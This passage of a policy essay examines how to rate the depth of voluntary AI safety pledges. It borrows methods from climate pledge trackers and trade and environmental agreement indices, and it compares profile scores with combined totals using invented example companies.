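An AI pledge would likewise need one rating for what it adds to the baseline and another for what the company did. The second rating requires evidence about the quantity the pledge promises. If the pledge promises days of testing, for example, the company would have to publish a log of them or let the testers publish one. Following Hans and colleagues, a rater could add a third rating for disclosure, so that readers can distinguish a company that did badly from one that disclosed little.

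#### Discount what the pledge leaves out

Türkiye counts the carbon its forests absorb towards its 2035 target but has not published how much it expects them to absorb. Climate Action Tracker therefore estimates the amount, states its assumption and excludes this carbon from the target, which raises the emissions limit from 643 to 694 million tonnes.

To do the same for an AI pledge, a rater needs a list of every model the company trains or runs, including cheaper versions and models it keeps for internal use. Elm might give 20 days of testing to each of two flagship models a year and none to six others, which averages 5 days per model. That average is probably too harsh, because the flagships may carry most of the risk, but there is no agreed way to weight models by risk. For now, a rater can publish the coverage, two models out of eight, next to the number of days.

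Some exclusions apply only in certain circumstances. Under several safety frameworks, a company may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model first. A rater could score such a framework twice, once with the exclusion applied and once without it.

#### Rate again on a schedule

In October 2025, Climate Action Tracker estimated that Türkiye would emit 534 to 611 million tonnes in 2030. Less than a year later, newer data had raised the estimate to 587 to 627 million. The baseline for an AI company could change much faster, and a yearly rating would also have missed several versions of Anthropic's policy. A rater could therefore publish ratings on a fixed date each year and also rate every new version of a framework when it comes out.

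Counting pledges again each year is not enough, because pledges can change while the count stays the same. In its sixth yearly count of over 4,000 governments and companies, Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) found that 92% had the same or a similar target status as the year before. But it also analyzed, for the first time, large companies that were quietly changing their targets. METR's list of AI safety frameworks was similarly stable in 2025, although xAI and Google DeepMind weakened the wording of theirs.

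Raters' methods change too. Climate Action Tracker (2025) acknowledged that Türkiye's policies moved up a category in an earlier assessment only because the raters had a new way of projecting emissions. The NewClimate Institute has updated its method every year, according to its *Behind the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor* (2026). When a method changes, the rater should apply the new one to the old pledge as well, so that readers can see how much of the difference in rating comes from the company.

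### Where the comparison with climate breaks down

Raters of climate pledges can add up and compare tonnes of carbon dioxide because each tonne warms the planet equally, whatever country or sector it comes from. AI safety has no equivalent unit. Days of testing can't be added up in the same way, for example, because a day of testing by experts with full access to a model is worth far more than a day of casual conversation with it.

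AI safety also lacks a benchmark like the 1.5°C pathways. Scientists can estimate how much the world can emit for a given amount of warming, but nobody can say how many days of testing make a model safe. A rater of AI pledges could therefore borrow the comparison between a target and current plans, which measures depth, but not the comparison with a benchmark, which gives countries their labels.

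The second difference is secrecy. Türkiye reports its emissions to the United Nations, and its energy policies are public, so outside researchers can build their own projections. An AI company's testing schedule and research budget are internal. Raters who depend on what companies publish can expect some commitments to be unclear. After four editions of the corporate climate ratings, Hans and colleagues could not work out what nearly a third of the targets meant.

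The third is that a country emits every year, whereas a company may never have to act on the Seoul promise to stop. Türkiye's emissions in 2024 are therefore good evidence about its emissions in 2030, but a year in which an AI company did not have to stop is almost no evidence about whether it would stop if it had to.

Some climate targets are also conditional. A developing country may promise a larger cut if richer countries help pay for it, and Climate Action Tracker assesses these promises separately from unconditional ones. Anyone can find out whether the money arrived, but an AI company itself determines whether its model has crossed a threshold.

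### Partial substitutes

Climate raters are relying less on tonnes of emissions as a measure. Hans and colleagues concluded that emission targets alone are "no longer fit for purpose", and they want companies to add targets for specific changes, such as the share of a carmaker's sales that are electric. Raters could use a similar set of concrete measures for AI commitments. Each would show a company's effort rather than the safety of its AI, and the company could inflate any of them.

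| Measure | What it would show | How a company could inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Days of outside testing, multiplied by the number of testers | How much scrutiny a model gets before release | Use inexperienced testers or give them little access |
| Share of staff who work on safety | How safety fares as the company grows | Relabel staff who work on product quality |
| Share of computing power for safety research | How much of its scarcest resource the company gives up | Count ordinary training that also makes a model more polite |

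Days of testing would be the easiest unit to adopt, because the testers can confirm them and the EU Code already gives 20 business days as an example. Computing power is the closest equivalent to a tonne of emissions, since a company can measure it exactly. But the company would still decide which work counts as safety research.

Shares are usually more informative than totals. Amazon promised to have 100,000 electric delivery vehicles by 2030. Hans and colleagues estimated that these would cover about 20% of its deliveries at 2023 levels, and the share will be smaller if the business grows. Similarly, an AI company that grows from 1,000 to 4,000 employees could double its safety staff from 100 to 200 while their share fell from 10% to 5%. A pledge to employ 200 safety staff would not reveal that fall. Shares can also mislead, because a company could raise its safety share by dismissing sales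 staff, so a rater would want both numbers.

None of these measures covers the promise to stop. A company could apply its current threshold to the models it has already built and publish how close each one came. The invented company Alder, whose threshold is a rise of 10 percentage points in biology students' success rate, might report that three successive models raised it by 1, 4 and 8 points. Outsiders would then know that the next model could reach the threshold and test Alder's promise. Birch, which objects only to models that would probably kill a million people, would have to report that no model had come anywhere near its threshold.

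## Can the five measures be combined into one score?

The five measures can easily be combined into one score, much as Climate Action Tracker averages its separate ratings of a country into one overall label. People comparing AI pledges might want that simplicity, but reasonable methods of combining the measures rank the provisions differently. With so few AI pledges to compare, five separate scores are usually more useful.

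### The scores in one table

Precision, obligation, delegation and verifiability are already scored from 0 to 4, so effective cost needs a 0 to 4 scale before the five can be combined. In the table below, 0 means no cost beyond existing plans, 1 means up to $1 million, 2 means $1–10 million, 3 means $10–100 million and 4 means more than $100 million. These are expected costs for one company, so they account for the chance that a promise never applies.

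| Text | Provision | Precision | Obligation | Delegation | Verifiability | Effective cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Red-team major releases | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0–1 |
| | Limit access to weights | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Unknown |
| | Mark audio and visual content | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1–2 |
| | Report on significant releases | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0–1 |
| | Manage the risks of AI | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
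| Seoul | Publish a safety framework | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0–1 |
| | Set thresholds | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0–1 |
| | Stop if safeguards cannot work | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0–4 |
| | Consider evaluation results | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | Share more with trusted actors | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Joint Commitment | Hire an external auditor | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0–2 |
| EU Code | Safety framework | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1–2 |
| | Risk criteria | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0–2 |
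| | External evaluation | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1–4 |
| | Incident reporting | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1–4 |

The last column contains ranges because effective cost depends on the company. Its figures are rough guesses, and one coder assigned all the scores.

### Three ways to combine them

Two Seoul provisions are a good test of a combined score because they are strong on different measures. The duty to publish a framework is clear and easy to check, but it requires little sacrifice. Keeping the promise to stop might one day require a company to give up a major product, but that promise is vague and hard to check.

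Suppose Alder, the invented company with a strict threshold for biological risk, had published a framework before it signed, so the duty to publish has no effective cost for it. Suppose also that, as in the earlier example of a company with a 10% chance of having to withhold a model, its promise to stop has an expected effective cost of $40 million, which scores 3.

Birch is the reverse. It had no framework and spent less than $1 million writing one, which scores 1. But its promise to stop will never cost it anything, because it objects only to models that would probably kill a million people.

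A plain average gives each measure a fifth of the weight. A weighted average might give effective cost half the weight and the other four measures an eighth each, because effective cost is the only one that measures depth in the strict sense. A third method uses the lowest of the five scores as the total, on the assumption that a promise is only as good as its weakest part.

| Method | Alder, publish | Alder, stop | Birch, publish | Birch, stop |
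|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Effective cost counts for half | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Lowest of the five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest of the five, ignoring delegation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For Alder, the duty to publish ranks above the other provision on a plain average, but below it once effective cost gets more than a third of the weight. For Birch, the duty to publish ranks higher under every method that doesn't tie the two provisions. The ranking can therefore depend on the signatory as well as the weights.

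The cap produces a tie at zero because neither provision gives outsiders any authority. It would also give zero to 41 of the 48 provisions in the White House and Seoul texts, and the other seven could score no more than 1. That is too harsh, because Anthropic's own policy had no outside judge yet probably contributed to the company's decision to strengthen its safeguards for Claude Opus 4. But a promise with no effective cost has no depth, however well it scores on the other measures. So a cap makes sense for effective cost but not for delegation.

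### How researchers score the depth of trade agreements

Trade researchers use a single number for depth. In *The design of international trade agreements*, Dür, Baccini and Elsig (2014) coded the texts of 587 agreements signed between 1945 and 2009. They used Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's definition of depth and measured it mainly in two ways.

One way to score trade agreements is a count from 0 to 7. An agreement gets a point if it aims to remove nearly all tariffs, and another for each of six other subjects on which it has a substantive provision: services, investment, product standards, government purchasing, competition and intellectual property. For example, a rule that foreign service companies must get the same treatment as domestic ones earns the services point, but a statement that the parties wish to open their services markets does not.

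The other measure estimates depth as a hidden trait. Intelligence tests do the same, inferring intelligence from the answers to many questions because nobody can observe it directly. Dür and colleagues recorded 48 yes-or-no facts about each agreement, such as whether it creates a common competition authority. They assumed that all 48 reflect a single underlying trait, and estimated that trait for each agreement with a statistical technique called the Rasch model.

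A simple count of all 48 provisions may overstate the depth of the most ambitious agreements, because many of the provisions tend to appear together.

The seven-point count and the hidden-trait estimate have a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match, so they mostly rate the same agreements as deep. But a third measure, from another statistical technique, has a correlation of only about 0.64 with each of them. All three led to the same conclusions about trade, though they must rate many individual agreements differently.

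Trade data give some reason to trust the index. In one of the study's stricter models, agreements with above-median depth raised trade between their members by about 47% five to fifteen years after signing, compared with about 11% for shallower agreements. AI researchers have no comparable outcome to test a score for pledges against.

Even so, the index measures what a text covers, not how far it departs from a baseline. A country that already treated foreign companies equally still gets the point for promising to continue. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the world trade system, accordingly links the range of issues an agreement covers to "de jure" depth, or depth on paper.

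The index also combines many signs of one characteristic, which is easier to justify than combining five different characteristics. Dür and colleagues left out enforcement and flexibility. DESTA (2025), the project that maintains the data, publishes separate indices for depth, flexibility and the strength of dispute settlement.

Merging those indices would hide differences between agreements. In *The politics of trade agreement design*, Baccini, Dür and Elsig (2015) found, with some qualifications, that deeper trade agreements also tend to be more flexible. If a combined score subtracted points for flexibility, a demanding agreement with escape clauses could score the same as a rigid agreement that asks for very little.

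### The environmental agreements

Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, also scored depth and enforcement separately, and so could test whether they go together. The sample was 50 environmental agreements signed by the United States. Ten referred to specific sanctions, fines or domestic enforcement. Another 35 had nothing stronger than non-binding arbitration, and the remaining five were worded too ambiguously to classify. The correlation between depth and enforcement was 0.74, so the deepest agreements generally had the strongest enforcement.

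Downs measured depth from members' behaviour rather than the agreement's text, estimating how much that behaviour had changed between signing and the latest published accounts of the agreement's impact. Downs called the result "admittedly crude". The baseline was the situation at signing, so changes that would have happened anyway counted towards an agreement's depth, such as those caused by a cheaper substitute for a pollutant coming onto the market.

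This method also mixes depth with compliance. If every member broke a demanding promise, the agreement would score zero. Suppose two treaties require the same cut in pollution, but only one has penalties, and only its members make the cut. That treaty would score as deeper although it required no more. The 0.74 may therefore mean that states attach penalties to demanding treaties, as Downs argues, or that penalties get states to keep their promises. Both are probably true to some extent.

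The two ways of coding depth would score the Seoul promise to stop differently. A count of provisions would give it a point on the day companies signed, while Downs's method would give it nothing until a company withheld a model.

### A six-part rating of AI governance

Tony Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates six AI governance arrangements, including the EU AI Act and US medical device regulation, on six dimensions. Each rating is strong, adequate, strained or failing. The paper counts the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the companies' own frameworks as one arrangement. It fails on four dimensions, the worst result of the six arrangements.

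| Dimension | What it asks | Voluntary commitments | Closest of the five measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Could the people affected reasonably accept the public reasons for decisions? | Failing | None |
| Accountability | Must companies justify their conduct to a body that can impose consequences? | Failing | Delegation and verifiability |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct or halt an AI system? | Strained | Delegation |
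| Non-domination | Can the people affected challenge decisions? | Failing | Delegation |
| Subsidiarity | Does authority sit at the lowest level that can use it effectively? | Strained | None |
| Institutional resilience | Would oversight survive the failure of one part? | Failing | None |

These criteria come from political theory and concern who holds power over AI. None of them measures how clearly a promise defines what a company must do, or what it adds to existing plans. A company could pledge half of its computing power to safety research and still fail on legitimacy if it negotiated the pledge in private with officials. A law that required only what companies already did would be shallow, even if it was legitimate and accountable.

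Rost calculates no overall score but counts how many dimensions are strained or failing. The count is six for the voluntary commitments, three for the EU AI Act and one for medical device regulation. It is also three for American courts' use of software to predict reoffending, which has the same rating as the AI Act on every dimension. So even six separate ratings can fail to distinguish a patchwork of court practices from a comprehensive law.

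### What can distort a total

Because the measures overlap, a total can count one fact several times. Putting a public promise into an enforceable contract normally raises obligation by one point and delegation by four, so this would lift the plain average by a full point. Rost's ratings also count some facts more than once. Anthropic's 2025 revision of its safety policy counts against the voluntary commitments under both accountability and non-domination, and President Trump's removal of federal safety requirements appears under three dimensions. The four failures are therefore not independent, and most of them come from the lack of any outside authority.

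There is no agreed reason to weight effective cost at a quarter of the total score instead of half, although the choice determines which of Alder's promises ranks first. Statistics can't settle the weights. A hidden-trait model can show which measures rise and fall together, but not which matter most. It would also reveal almost nothing about delegation, because nearly all the pledges score 0 on that measure.

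Averaging the five scores can rank a trivial promise above more substantial ones. Suppose a company pledges to publish, by December 31 each year, a complete list of the models it released that year, and to accept a law firm's ruling on whether the list is complete. This pledge would score 4 for precision, 3 for obligation, 3 for delegation, 4 for verifiability and 0 for effective cost, because the releases are already public. Its plain average of 2.8 would be higher than that of every White House and Seoul provision in the table. Even with half the weight on effective cost, it would score 1.8, ahead of Alder's duty to publish a framework.

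A company could add ten promises like this to a weak pledge and raise the average for the whole text. Companies have little reason to do so today, because nothing depends on their score. That would change if governments or investors began to use such a score.

Capping the total at the score for effective cost would stop this trick, since the list of models would then score 0. But a company could then understate what it had already planned to do. A fixed list of subjects, like the one in the trade index, also helps, because a second clause on the same subject adds no points. However, a company could still get every point by writing one modest clause on each subject.

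A combined score can rank a provision highly even if it matters little to safety. On a plain average, marking AI-generated images and audio scores 1.8 to 2.0, while Alder's promise to withhold a dangerous model scores 1.6. Someone who worries mainly about faked videos might accept that order, but someone who worries about biological weapons would not. Adding a weight for importance would turn the score into an opinion about which risks matter. Comparing provisions on the same subject is better because it leaves readers to decide how much they care about each subject.

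### When to use a profile and when to use a total

Separate scores can sometimes settle a comparison without any weights. The EU Code's provision on external evaluation scores higher than Seoul's on all five measures, so it ranks higher under any weighting. The Code's provision on incidents scores at least as high as the nearest Seoul provision on every measure. For safety frameworks and risk criteria, though, the Code scores higher on delegation but lower on verifiability, because outsiders see less. A total would hide that trade-off, which a government choosing between the two approaches would most need to know about.

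A profile also shows what to fix. The promise to stop needs a shared threshold and someone to check it, while the duty to publish a framework needs more demanding contents. A profile also shows mismatches, such as high ambition with weak enforcement. Downs points to a long series of fishing agreements with this combination, which had the expected compliance problems. An average would have made them look moderate.

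A combined score is useful when there are too many texts to compare one by one. Dür and colleagues scored 587 trade agreements and found that depth changed little for half a century after 1945, then rose sharply. They also found exceptions, such as two agreements that Venezuela signed in 2008, which scored zero. Downs also used a single depth score to compare groups of environmental agreements. The median agreement that started with few members and strong enforcement was 53% deeper than the median agreement that started with broad membership and soft obligations. The exact percentage means little on such a crude scale, but the direction of the difference is informative.

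For AI, a total score could help track one company's frameworks over several years, if the scoring rules stayed the same, or identify the weakest provisions in a long text for closer reading. It can also show how much frameworks could improve, as Stelling and colleagues did by comparing each safety framework with the best practice among its peers.

Anyone who publishes a total should publish the five scores beside it and test whether the order stays the same across a range of plausible weights. If some provisions change order, as Alder's two promises do, they should share a rank.
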